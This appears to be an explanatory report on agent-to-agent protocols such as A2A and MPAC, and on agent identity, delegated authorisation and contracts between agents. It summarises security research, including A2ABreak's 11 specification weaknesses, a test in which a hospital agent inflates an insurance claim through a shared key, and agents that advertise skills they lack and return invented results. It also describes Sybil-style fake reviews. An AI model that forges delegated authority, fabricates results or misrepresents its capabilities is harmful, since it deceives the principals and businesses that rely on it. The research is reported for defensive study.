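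The last four states in the table are final, so if the shop now prefers Saturday, its agent has to start a new task. It can attach the same context identifier so that the carrier's agent can link the two tasks. "Completed" refers only to the booking. The van doesn't move until Friday, and no task state records whether it arrives.

The shop's agent can follow progress by asking repeatedly, keeping a connection open to receive each update as it happens, or giving the carrier an address for updates. By default, sending a message keeps the client waiting until the task finishes or needs input, which Ghumare considers sensible for a five-second answer and bad for a twenty-minute job. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is inconsistent about this default. Its description of the sending operation requires an immediate return, but its list of settings makes waiting the default, so developers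 could build clients that expect different behaviour.

Other rules leave more to the developer than a shop might expect. If the connection drops after the shop's agent sends its request, the agent can't tell whether the carrier received it. Sending it again is safe only if the carrier's agent recognises the duplicate. The specification allows this check but doesn't require it, so the shop may end up with two vans. Cancelling the second may not work either, because the carrier's agent is only required to attempt the cancellation. The specification also warns clients not to rely on messages for anything critical, since an agent may not store them all. A condition such as the driver waiting only ten minutes therefore belongs in the artifact, because if the carrier mentions it only in a status message, it may be missing from the record when the two sides argue about it.

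A2A has no equivalent of the announcement and bids in Smith's Contract Net Protocol. To compare three carriers, the shop's agent must open a task with each and state in the text that the request is for a quote, not a booking.

The saving from N × M to N + M also shrinks when the parties use different versions. Ghumare warns that almost everything in the 2025 guides to A2A, including Ghumare's own, is now wrong at the level of individual fields. A request without a version number counts as version 0.3, so an agent that supports only 1.0 returns an error. An agent can support both versions, but its developer then has to maintain both. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the second part of Ghumare's guide, notes that the JavaScript toolkit reached 1.0 four months after the specification.

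### What the client cannot see

During the booking, the shop's agent saw a card, a few messages, a series of states and a result, but not how the carrier's agent chose the van. A2A's term for this is opaque execution, which means that agents work together using what they declare and exchange, without revealing their reasoning, plans or tools.

Opacity makes cooperation between firms much easier. The carrier can keep its routes, customer list and pricing rules private, and few carriers would connect their agents to a stranger's if doing so exposed their internal systems. The carrier can also replace its language model, or put a human dispatcher behind the same interface, without the shop having to change anything.

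The drawback is that the client can't check how the other agent reached its answer. Suppose the carrier's agent replies that Friday is full and Saturday costs more. The carrier may have no van, it may be saving Friday for a better customer, or its model may have made up the answer without consulting the schedule. The shop's agent would see the same states and the same artifact in each case. It also can't see whether the carrier passed the job to a subcontractor, or where the shop's address and door code went.

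Lotfi and colleagues point out that an agent can follow every rule of A2A while it advertises a skill it lacks and returns invented results, and the protocol will raise no error. (A signed card proves who published it, not that its claims are true.)

The client can check the outcome. This is easy for a delivery, because the client can confirm whether the van arrived on Friday. A legal opinion or a market forecast is harder to check, since the client probably delegated the job because it lacked the expertise to judge the result. It can ask for sources or a second agent's view, but it has to arrange these itself.

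Lotfi and colleagues contrast this with MCP, whose servers they describe as tools fully controlled by whoever runs the agent. That is true of a server the shop runs on its own machines. But Saboo and Overholt observe that the teams that built the underlying systems maintain the MCP servers for those systems. When such a team works for another company, the shop can't see inside its server either.

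### Searching for an agent

A client can use the fixed path for Agent Cards only if it already knows the carrier's domain. A2A doesn't prescribe how the client finds that domain, so in practice somebody types in the address or the client consults a list.

Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) is a proposed search layer for finding other agents. Version 0.91 of the *ARD Specification*, dated 26 August 2026, comes from Junjie Bu of Google, R.V. Guha, and Shaun Smith of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Organisations publish a catalog, a file on their own domain that lists the tools, skills and agents they offer, and registries collect these catalogs and let agents search them by describing a task (InfoQ, 2026).

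The shop's agent might ask a registry for a carrier that can deliver two pallets across town on Friday. The registry returns several carriers, along with data for verifying who published each entry. According to Google's announcement, *The Agentic Resource Discovery Specification*, ARD is not involved after that. The shop's agent contacts a carrier through A2A or whatever protocol the carrier uses.

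A separate search service is useful because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Most agents today choose a tool by reading the descriptions of all the available tools, which works for twenty tools but not for a million. A registry can also use information that doesn't appear in a description, such as how often others use an agent.

The first implementations are narrower. Microsoft describes an agent finder from GitHub, its code-hosting company, that searches either a curated public catalog or a company's private registry. A private registry suits a cautious principal because it limits the agent's search to approved carriers. On the open web, whoever runs a registry decides which carrier is listed first, and carriers will write their entries to rank well. Ghumare already describes the sample requests on an Agent Card as "closer to product copy than to documentation".

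### When nobody is in charge

In an A2A task, one agent asks another to do some work, and the other does it or declines. Some problems between agents arise without any such request. Suppose the shop shares a loading bay with the bakery next door. The shop's agent has booked its pallets for 14:00 to 16:00 on Friday, and the bakery's agent has booked a flour delivery for 15:00. Both carriers did what their clients asked, but their vans will need the bay at the same time. Neither agent can give the other orders, and neither had any reason to tell the other its plans.

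In *MPAC*, Qian, Fang and Li (2026) propose the Multi-Principal Agent Coordination Protocol for such cases. They argue that MCP and A2A both assume a single principal who owns and trusts every agent. That claim is too strong for A2A, whose specification is meant for agents from different vendors. The shop and the carrier, for example, are separate principals. But A2A lacks a procedure for equals who want to use or change the same thing.

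In MPAC, agents join a session run by a coordinator, a program that checks plans for clashes and puts all changes in a single order. For the loading bay, the procedure would go as follows:

1. Each agent declares what it intends to do before doing it. The shop's agent states its objective (unload two pallets), its scope (the bay, Friday 14:00 to 16:00), its priority and when the declaration expires.
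2. The coordinator compares the scopes, finds the overlap and sends both agents a conflict report that states the kind of conflict, its severity and the parties.
3. Each agent replies that it has seen the report, accepts it or disputes it, and can give reasons. The bakery's agent might agree to move the flour to 16:00.
4. If they can't agree, the conflict goes to an arbiter designated for the session, such as the building's manager, who issues a binding decision.
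5. If no decision comes before a deadline, the coordinator freezes the disputed scope and rejects any new booking that touches it.

MPAC lets agents either make a change and report it afterwards, or propose a change and wait for permission. Qian and colleagues recommend the second for coordination between organisations. Each report includes a hash of the resource before the change, so the coordinator can reject a change based on an outdated version.

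Freezing stops the two agents from overwriting each other's plans, but it favours the agent that can more easily wait. If the flour can wait until Monday but the filters can't, the bakery's agent loses little by disputing until the deadline passes.

In one demonstration, two agents running on Anthropic's Claude edited the same software. One planned to fix a security flaw and the other to remove duplicated code, and their plans overlapped in two files. The coordinator reported the overlap, and both agents independently proposed that the security fix go first. The second agent then tried to submit work based on the old versions of the files. The coordinator rejected the work, and the agent redid it using the new versions.

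Qian and colleagues also timed three agents reviewing a change that affected three parts of a program. The review took 131.76 seconds when the agents worked one after another with a human passing information between them, and 27.38 seconds with MPAC. The time agents spent waiting or redoing work fell from 68.65 to 3.02 seconds, while the time they spent on decisions changed little, from 63.11 to 57.13 seconds.

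Qian and colleagues acknowledge that they ran each version only once. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the MPAC agents had a protocol and worked in parallel. Even without waiting, three agents taking turns would have needed about 63 seconds, so the further drop to 27 comes from working in parallel. Some of the waiting must also have come from taking turns. Isolating the protocol's contribution would require a third run, in which the agents work in parallel without declaring anything, and a count of the resulting clashes. The timings also don't measure the quality of the reviews.

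The agents in these demonstrations were cooperative, and the specification assumes an honest coordinator. Real principals would first have to agree on who runs the coordinator, since it sees everyone's plans. Between competitors, the declarations themselves may be a problem. If the agents of two rival shops each declared which half of the city they meant to serve, they would be following MPAC's first step exactly, but they could also be dividing the market.

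### When more agents make results worse

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest controlled comparison of coordination structures, tested 260 combinations of model, structure and task with agents that shared a principal. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, whether it used one agent or several.

They compared the single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents worked alone, and a final step combined their answers. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, an agent that hands out work and checks it. Decentralised agents talked directly to one another. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator, but their agents could also talk directly to one another.

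The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a centralised team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. This is a relative gain, so a score of 30 would become about 54. On web research, decentralised teams gained 9.2%. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, all four kinds of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

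Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call a coordination tax. A single agent can see its whole history, whereas agents in a team lose some information when they compress what they know into messages. They also spend part of a fixed budget on writing and reading those messages. When a plan has to hold together from start to finish, these drawbacks outweigh what the extra agents contribute. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could already solve more than about 45% of a task, because there was less left to gain. Models have improved considerably since 2025, so single agents probably now exceed that threshold on more tasks, although the threshold may also have changed.

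OpenAI's success with thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't contradict these results, because OpenAI did not hold the budget fixed and its groups could try different approaches side by side.

Team structure also affected how errors spread. Independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 in centralised teams, where the orchestrator could catch a mistake before it reached the final answer. Agents working for different principals often have no such orchestrator. In MPAC, the coordinator checks whether plans overlap and whether a change is based on current data, but not whether the work is correct.

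These findings are more useful for ranking structures than for predicting scores. Kim and colleagues' statistical model accounts for only about 37% of the variation in performance, but it identified the best structure for 87% of held-out task configurations. The findings are also of little help in deciding whether a shop should use a carrier's agent. They apply to a company that splits its own work among agents in the hope of a better result, whereas the shop contacts the carrier because it needs the carrier's vans.

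The choice of protocol can also affect success rates and speed. *ProtocolBench* (2025) compared A2A with Agora, the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). A2A had the highest average success rate, about 1.77 times ACP's. In a test with many requests, A2A and ACP were equally fast within the margin of error, and both were faster than Agora and ANP. *The Cost of a Hop* (2026) cites *ProtocolBench* as finding that the choice of protocol can change completion time by up to 36.5%. IBM merged ACP into A2A in August 2025, so developers no longer need to choose between those two.

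Speed comparisons usually show larger ratios when they measure a smaller part of the job. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026) reports that messages in a customer-support system with three agents took 8.4 to 9.6 times longer with A2A's software kit than with NLIP on two laptops, and about 4 times longer on a faster one. Most of the gap came from opening connections. The test excluded the time the language models took to generate answers. If a model needs ten seconds to do that, a user may not notice the difference.

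*Empirical Comparison of Agent Communication Protocols for Task Orchestration* (2026) compared MCP and A2A in 450 runs. MCP was faster for simple queries. For complex ones, A2A used 3.1 times fewer tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) and cost 39% less. But the two protocols do different jobs, so the study in effect compared one agent that has many tools with several agents that have a few each. The single agent had to keep every tool's output in its working text, which made each further step more expensive.

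### Support and use

The A2A project says more than 150 organisations back the protocol. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) also reports that it runs in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, and that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services.

By contrast, Reid and colleagues at the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute found in mid-2026 that firms rarely connect their agents deliberately. Some customer-service systems did pass a query from one agent to another, but usually in a single hand-off that included the whole conversation, and often with only one agent active at a time. Such a system has little need for task states or Agent Cards.

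Both accounts can be true. Many of A2A's backers sell software and cloud services, and suppliers often support a standard before their customers use it. Reid and colleagues spoke mostly to potential users. Agents themselves are no longer rare. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which 57% of professionals reported having them in production. The number of tasks passed between organisations each month would be better evidence of use than the number of supporters, but neither the A2A project nor Reid and colleagues report it.

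The closest to a direct measurement of A2A's use comes from Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, who looked for public Agent Cards on 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310, or about one for every 116,000 domains. The scan would have missed agents inside company networks and those whose addresses partners enter by hand, so A2A may be used much more widely than this suggests. But a shop's agent looking for a carrier it has never dealt with wouldn't be able to find those agents either.

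## Proving who an agent is and what it may do

Suppose a carrier's agent receives a booking from an agent it has never dealt with, for two pallets of water filters to be delivered to Mill Lane on Friday at the shop's expense. Before sending a van, the carrier needs to know who published the calling agent, which running copy of it is calling, which principal that copy acts for, and what that principal has allowed it to do.

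People often call all of this "identity", but answering one of these questions rarely answers the others. The agent may be genuine software from a well-known company, but thousands of customers run copies of it, and a thief could too. The carrier may recognise the copy that called yesterday without knowing who owns it. Or it may know that the copy works for the shop, but not that the shop's owner allowed it only to ask for quotes. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service can also confirm that an agent is authorised to take an action without learning which person authorised it.

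### Signed cards

A digital signature helps with the question of who published something. The publisher's software generates two linked numbers: a private key, which the publisher keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. A carrier would use them for its Agent Card as follows:

1. The carrier's software computes a hash of the card.
2. It uses the hash and the private key to compute the signature, and attaches it to the card.
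3. The shop's agent fetches the card, computes the hash itself, and uses the public key to check that the signature fits.

The check fails if anyone has changed a single character of the card since the carrier signed it. But A2A makes signing optional, and the shop can rely on the check only if it has good reason to trust the key. If the shop's agent takes the key from wherever the card points, a valid signature shows only that the card and the key have the same source.

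Even with the right key, a carrier that owns one bicycle can sign the sentence "Delivers pallets anywhere in the city", because a signature doesn't depend on whether the text is true. But the signature does make the claim hard to disown, since a shop that keeps the signed card can later show a marketplace or a court that the carrier published it.

### Tokens

An agent usually shows what it may do by presenting an access token. The shop's owner logs in at the carrier's website and approves a list of actions. The carrier's login server then issues a token, a short record that might permit its holder to book deliveries on the shop's account until 18:00. The agent attaches the token to each request, and the booking system checks that the token is genuine, that it hasn't expired and that it covers the request. The agent never sees the owner's password. OAuth 2.0, the login method listed on the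 carrier's card in the earlier example, works roughly like this.

Many people skip these steps. Users commonly give agents their own passwords, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The carrier then can't tell the agent from the owner, so if the agent orders 40 pallets by mistake, the carrier's log will show that the owner ordered them. Some developers give their agents permanent keys to a whole service and leave copies in configuration files and logs.

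An ordinary token is a "bearer" token, which works for whoever presents it, like a cinema ticket. NIST recommends tokens that expire soon, permit little and work at only one service. It also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), a standard that ties a token to the agent's public key. The agent signs each request with the matching private key, so a thief who finds the token in a log can't use it without also stealing the key. On 15 September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens.

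An agent with a token that permits bookings can book 40 pallets as easily as 2 unless the token includes a limit. Rich Authorization Requests, an addition to OAuth, provides a way to specify such limits, but somebody still has to decide what they should be.

### Which copy is calling

A company may run hundreds of copies of one agent, each for a few minutes and for a different customer. If they all share a login, the company can't shut out one faulty copy without shutting out the rest, and its logs won't show which copy did what.

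The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent its own short-lived identity, tied to facts others can verify, such as a signature of its current code and model. Services would check these facts again at every critical operation, so an operator could quickly isolate an altered agent. These checks would catch an agent whose code or model someone had replaced, but would probably miss one that had just obeyed a prompt injection, because the injection changes neither.

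When an agent starts a subagent for part of a job, it is also unclear what the service the subagent contacts needs to know about the subagent, its parent or the person behind both. According to Flanagan, a joint session at the November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in San Francisco discussed whether OAuth's client identifiers stand for a piece of software or for one running instance of it. Existing practice does not consistently distinguish the two.

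Specialists disagree about how far existing identity systems can be adapted to AI agents. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) calls them "fundamentally inadequate" for large numbers of short-lived, interdependent agents. NIST expects solutions to build on current standards and notes that short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens are already available. NIST's view is convincing for a company that manages its own agents, since the company can issue every identity itself. It is less convincing for agents used by the public. NIST concedes that a business has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may struggle to distinguish it from a human. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) similarly separates best practices for today's protocols from the complex long-term questions raised by delegated authority and agent-centred identity.

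### Three agents and a locked door

Identity checks between neighbouring agents stop being enough when agents delegate work. Suppose the shop's agent books the delivery with the carrier's agent. The carrier has no free van, so its agent passes the job to a local van firm's agent. The shop is closed on Friday afternoon, so the van firm's agent asks the shop's electronic lock to open the storeroom.

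Under A2A, each agent authenticates to the next. The carrier can verify that the request comes from the shop, the van firm can verify the carrier, and the lock can verify the van firm. But the lock has no prior relationship with the van firm. Lotfi and colleagues explain that A2A establishes identity separately for each connection and doesn't pass it along the chain, so the lock can't use the protocol to confirm that the request began with the shop. It must either refuse a legitimate delivery or open the door to an unknown company.

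Asking the owner is not enough to solve this. A2A lets an agent pause a task when it needs a further login, and the request travels back up the chain. When it reaches the owner, it appears to come from the shop's own agent. The protocol doesn't supply the name of the agent that needs access or the number of hand-overs in between. NIST also warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests learn to click "allow" without reading them.

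Each hand-over could instead come with a signed statement that names the next party and its public key:

| Signed by | Given to | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Carrier's agent | Charge up to 150 for this order, and open the storeroom on Friday between 14:00 and 16:00 |
| Carrier's agent | Van firm's agent | Open the storeroom on Friday between 14:00 and 16:00 |
| Van firm's agent | Lock | (A request to open the storeroom at 14:20) |

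The lock needs only the shop's public key in advance. It checks that the shop signed the first statement, that the carrier named there signed the second, and that the van firm named in the second signed the request. It then checks that each set of permissions fits within the one before. If P₁ is the set of actions the shop allowed and P₂ is the set the carrier passed on, P₂ must be a subset of P₁, and the request must belong to P₂. If the carrier tried to pass on access for the whole weekend, this check would fail. The van firm does not get permission to spend the shop's money, because the carrier left that out.

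This works well for times and amounts, which software can compare. It works poorly for a permission such as "do whatever is needed to complete the delivery", because the lock would have to determine whether opening a second door is needed. The statements also don't stop the driver from stealing filters once the door is open. If the shop cancels the order at noon, the permission remains valid until 16:00 unless someone revokes it at the lock.

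Most of the parts needed to prove who an agent is and what it may do already exist. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) mentions an OAuth standard for signed delegation chains, another that restricts a token to one recipient, and DPoP. It argues that the difficulty is that agent protocols treat these as optional, so no agent can rely on the others to use them. Lotfi and Karim also worked on the A2A analysis, so the two papers don't independently support each other. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which would carry the context of an authorisation along a chain so that permissions shrink as agents delegate.

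### Testing a chain

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska tested safeguards of this kind in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (November 2026), using a small insurance workflow with invented health data. A client program starts a claim, the patient's agent states what it authorises, the hospital's agent checks the claim and passes it on, and the insurer's agent decides. The authorisation fixes the maximum amount, beneficiary, coverage, treatment and permitted action.

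They ran four versions of the workflow, each of which added a layer to the one before:

| Version | Median security processing | Message size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A workflow | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| With signed information about the current caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| With evidence of the original authorisation | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| With a signature on each request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

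The evidence of the original authorisation contains a hash of its terms, the path of agents so far, an expiry time and a number that the insurer accepts only once. Each request also has its own single-use number, but the authorisation needs a separate one because someone could otherwise reuse an old authorisation in a new, correctly signed request.

The researchers then tried 15 kinds of tampering, including a false sender, altered terms, an unexpected agent in the path and a repeated request. The checks rejected all but one, a widened permission. In a separate test of the path check, the researchers added the right to approve reimbursements to the permissions the patient's agent had passed to the hospital's agent, and the check accepted it. The software verified that the right agents appeared in the right order but did not compare one permission with the next.

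The most important result was outside the 15. The prototype protected the authorisation with a code computed from a secret key that several agents shared. Anyone who can check such a code can also create one, whereas checking a digital signature requires only the public key. Donno and colleagues gave the hospital's agent the shared key, which an honest hospital would need, and had it raise the maximum amount from €120 to €9,000. The insurer's agent accepted the claim. The cryptography had worked as designed, but the insurer needed to know that the patient's agent had written the authorisation, and the code proved only that one of the agents with the key had written it.

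A score of 14 out of 15 shouldn't be read as a 93% chance of stopping an attack, because the researchers chose the conditions themselves, and five of the 15 made the same sort of change to five different fields. They also repeated five conditions 100 times each, and the software rejected all 500 attempts, but they say these runs only confirm that it behaves consistently. The workflow had a fixed path that every agent knew in advance, whereas agents in an open market choose their partners as they go. Restarting a program also erased the record of used numbers.

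Processing time is unlikely to be the obstacle. Five milliseconds is very little next to the seconds a language model may need to write a reply, although the measurement excludes the network. The lock would need one of the remedies that Donno and colleagues suggest: keeping the originator's signature through the whole chain, having each agent sign its own hand-over, or using permissions that an intermediary can only reduce. These would require every party to manage more keys and credentials, which is probably harder than the computation.

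### Eleven weaknesses in a standard

The missing origin is one of 11 weaknesses that Lotfi and colleagues reported in September 2026. Their system, A2ABreak, examines the text of the A2A standard. Language models broke version 1.0 into 929 short statements. The system combined the 283 that described states or changes of state into a map with 37 states and 76 transitions, covering an exchange from the first look at an Agent Card to the end of a task. It then searched the map for sequences of permitted steps that would defeat one of the standard's security goals.

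Lotfi and colleagues assumed that everyone follows every rule, including the recommendations, and turns on every optional safeguard, such as card signing. Correcting a programming error would therefore not remove these weaknesses:

| Stage | What the standard lacks |
|---|---|
| Finding an agent | Proof of claimed skills; a sound basis for trusting the key behind a signed card |
| Starting a task | Ownership of conversations |
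| Doing the work | A reliable end to live updates once access is withdrawn; protection for results sent in pieces; protection when several requests arrive at once; checks on the address that receives updates |
| Pausing for input or login | Limits on how much access a further login grants; the origin of delegated authority; protection against agents that wait for each other in a circle; a time limit on pauses |

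A conversation without an owner can expose a customer's business, which is more serious than the nuisance of a task that stays paused forever. In the earlier example, the shop's agent attached a context identifier to a second task so that the carrier could link it to the first. A2A ties each task to the client that created it but has no such rule for the conversation that tasks belong to. Lotfi and colleagues propose that the carrier record whoever starts a conversation as its owner and refuse anyone else the owner hasn't authorised.

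For delegated authority, Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that identifies the originator and the chain of delegation, much like the statements in the storeroom example. For skills, they propose a statement, signed by a third party and valid until a set date, that the agent with a particular key has a particular skill. A client would have to check the statement before delegating a sensitive task, and would accept signing keys only from sources it already trusted. For example, a trade association might certify that a carrier can handle refrigerated goods. The certificate would give a shop someone else to hold accountable, but Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that it wouldn't guarantee how the agent behaves while it runs.

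The reliability of the list of 11 depends on human reviewers as well as on the software. Over five runs, A2ABreak produced 17 candidates, and 16 passed its automated check. Three of the researchers reviewed those 16 by hand, confirmed 11, marked one as a duplicate and rejected four because existing rules already prevented them. The reported precision of 73.3% is 11 out of the 15 distinct findings, so without the human review about one in four would have been a false alarm.

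The list is also probably incomplete. On 14 other protocols that researchers had already mapped reliably, the system found 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, even when a language model matched entries by meaning instead of exact name. If it missed a similar share of A2A's transitions, it could have missed weaknesses that depend on them.

However, a gap in the standard doesn't mean every product has it. A carrier can already tie conversations to logins if its developers think of it. Under A2ABreak's rules, vaguely leaving a safeguard to developers counts as a gap, though a defender of A2A might call it reasonable flexibility. Lotfi and colleagues' argument is stronger when a safeguard requires agents to cooperate. One carrier can protect its own conversations, but it can't verify where an order came from if the agents before it don't pass that information on. Lotfi and colleagues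 also built machine-checked models of weaknesses in conversations, delegation and skills. In each model, A2A's existing protections failed to prevent the problem, but adding the proposed safeguard prevented it.

Lotfi and colleagues reported the two findings they considered most severe, on conversations and delegated authority, to the project's maintainers and proposed fixes. They write that A2A's technical steering committee has responded and is working with them on the specification. This is encouraging, but the standard has not changed yet, and agents that follow the current version will stay in use for some time after a revised one appears.

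### Identifiers for agents

Certificates and signed chains help before a transaction, but after something goes wrong, someone has to work out which agent did it and who is responsible for that agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan, Wei and colleagues, proposes shared systems outside the agents themselves for this kind of attribution. Identity binding would link an agent or its actions to a legally responsible person or company. Certification would back up claims about an agent's properties or behaviour. An agent ID would distinguish each running instance from others and carry information about it. The shop could then complain about a particular instance and know which company to bill, even if it knew nothing about the software.

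This proposal has not been tested. Lotfi and Karim observe that identifiers and activity logs for agents are neither standardised nor mandatory, and that they cost money and reduce privacy. Even large organisations with full control of their own networks have not fully worked out how to identify agents. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August 2026 that the government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies.

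Several groups are working on parts of the problem. AGNTCY, a project for connecting agents, describes a common framework of verifiable credentials for agents, MCP servers and whole multi-agent systems in *Identity*. At NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) opened a consultation in February that drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In its August post, NIST took the position that each agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. NIST also promised a sequel on principles, and published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) on 27 October. These are blog posts, so no carrier or shop has to follow them.

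The IETF's November meeting also included an exploratory session called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability. Flanagan, who took part in the meeting, came away asking why anyone wants to identify agents. Establishing liability after a bad purchase requires a record of who was involved and what authority they had. Blocking malicious traffic requires something else, and a website that only wants to serve agents more efficiently may not need to identify them at all.

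### What an identifier gives away

Suppose a woman uses one agent to order medicine, look for a cheaper flat and apply for a new job. The pharmacy, the landlord and the recruiter each learn a little about her. If the agent shows all three the same identifier, anyone who obtains their records can combine them into a profile of her, which her employer might be willing to pay for.

Websites already track people in much this way, but Flanagan argues that agents could reveal more. A browsing record shows that somebody visited several airlines' websites, while her agent's instructions may also show that she needs a seat suited to a medical condition, has a spending limit, and must arrive in time for an interview her employer doesn't know about. Signed delegation chains can add to the exposure because they are designed to pass information about the originator to parties further along. In the storeroom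 example, the lock would receive the detail that the shop had authorised the carrier to charge up to 150, which it doesn't need.

Selective disclosure lets an agent prove one fact from a credential without showing the rest. Suppose a bank issues the shop a credential with five facts: its name, its address, its registration number, its date of founding, and that it can pay bills of up to 1,000. For each fact, the bank's software adds a long random number and computes a hash of the two together. The bank signs the list of five hashes. To prove to the carrier that the shop can pay, the shop's agent sends the signed list, the fact about payment and that fact's random number. The carrier computes the hash and finds it on the list. It can't work out the other four facts, because it would have to guess their random numbers too.

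The same method could hide parts of a delegation chain, so that the lock receives the Friday slot and not the price limit. But hiding facts doesn't by itself prevent transactions from being linked. If the shop's agent shows the same signed list to two carriers, they can recognise it even though each learned only one fact. To prevent this, the bank can issue a batch of single-use credentials or use more advanced cryptography that makes every proof look different. Even then, transactions can be linked through delivery addresses and the records that most payments leave.

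Privacy can also protect fraudsters, because a shop that has paid for a delivery that never came needs to know whom to sue. A trusted third party could hold the principal's name and release it only in a dispute, but its records would then attract thieves and governments. The privacy objection seems strongest against a permanent identifier that an agent must show everywhere. It is much weaker against proof that somebody authorized a particular order, and for an ordinary purchase, most of what the seller needs is that proof and a working payment.

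### When a new name costs almost nothing

Reputation and bans need some form of linking, since a marketplace can't exclude an agent it doesn't recognise. Suppose a dishonest agent collects 300 in deposits for deliveries it never makes, and the marketplace then bans it. If its operator can start another copy under a new name for 1, the ban reduces the profit from 300 to 299. Copying the software takes seconds, far less than the years a human trader may need to rebuild a good name.

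Banning an agent's software instead of its name hardly helps, because the operator can change one character of the code to change its hash. If the agent runs on a popular commercial model, banning that model would mostly affect honest customers.

An owner can also use copies of an agent to fake a good reputation. If 20 copies each review all the others once, they produce 380 reviews (20 × 19), and each can carry a valid signature from the copy that wrote it. The signatures prove that 20 keys were used, but not that one person holds them all. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack.

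Even an honestly earned reputation can mislead. A carrier's agent may complete 1,000 bookings without an error before its operator switches to a cheaper model under the same name. The record is still accurate, but most of it comes from the old model. Tying each review to the version of the agent that did the work would help, but the agent would then have few reviews after every update.

A marketplace can make new names more expensive. If it requires a deposit of 500 that cheats forfeit, the dishonest agent loses 200 instead of gaining 299. But an honest newcomer must also raise 500 before its first sale, which favors established firms. Alternatively, the marketplace can tie each agent to something its operator can't easily copy, such as a registered company or a verified person. A ban then covers all of that operator's agents, although the operator may be able to evade it by setting up another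 company.

Tying agents to verified people brings back the privacy problem, though cryptography can reduce it. An issuer could check each person once and give them a credential that produces only one pseudonym per marketplace. Someone who cheated could not return to the same marketplace under a new name, and two marketplaces could not tell that their pseudonyms belonged to the same customer. The cheater could still join another marketplace with a clean record. Shared ban lists would prevent this, but only by linking the pseudonyms that the scheme keeps separate.

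## Promises that agents can make binding

If the other side knows whom an agent works for, it knows whom to blame for a broken promise, but that doesn't give the agent a reason to keep one. Suppose two courier firms keep a shared list of loading docks, broken lifts and blocked entrances. Each firm's agent can add what its drivers find, or it can copy the other firm's entries and add nothing. If both contribute, each firm gains 3. If neither does, the list goes out of date and each gains 1. If only one contributes, it gains 0, because it did all the work and helped a rival, while the other gains 5.

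Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other agent does, an agent gets more by copying. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other contributes, and 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't. Two agents that each look after their own firm therefore both copy and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had contributed.

The agents can promise beforehand to contribute, but a promise doesn't change any of the four payoffs. An agent that believes the other's promise still does best by copying, which gives it a payoff of 5. Talk works better where agents share a goal, as when cars clear a path for an ambulance. Logging the promise as a public commitment would make a breach easy to prove but wouldn't penalize it.

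### A fine of 3

Now suppose that both agents first sign a contract. An agent that copies without contributing must pay the other 3. If both copy, both pay, and the payments cancel out. One agent's gains then change as follows:

| Its choice | No contract, other contributes | No contract, other copies | Contract, other contributes | Contract, other copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
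| Copy | 5 | 1 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 − 3 + 3 = 1 |

Contributing now earns 3 whatever the other agent does, while copying earns 2 if the other agent contributes and 1 if it copies, so contributing is always the better choice. Each agent also has a reason to sign the contract, because without it each earns only 1. The fine must be larger than 2, which is how much more an agent would otherwise earn by copying when the other contributes.

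Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, proved a general version of this result. One agent proposes payments that depend on what happens, and any other agent can veto them. The contract forbids nothing and only changes what each action earns. If the agents can observe everything and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every stable outcome produces the largest possible total gain. (Stable here means that no agent could do better by changing its plan at any stage.)

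Payments can also work where a bare promise would not. In one game that Christoffersen and colleagues tested, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so no agent would sign a promise to do it, but an agent will clean if another pays it per piece of rubbish. The researchers trained groups of two, four and eight simple learning agents on several such games. In the prisoner's dilemma, groups of all three sizes reached the best joint result with contracts, while agents that could only give each other gifts did much worse.

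The theorem covers the total but not how the agents share it. An agent that makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer can keep nearly all the gain. In the courier example, it could add a signing fee of just under 2, leaving itself with almost 5 and the other agent with barely more than the 1 it would get by refusing. Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve this, because the total may then fall short of the maximum. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who care about fairness limit the size of the payments, though they accept that this may reduce the total.

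### Holding the money in advance

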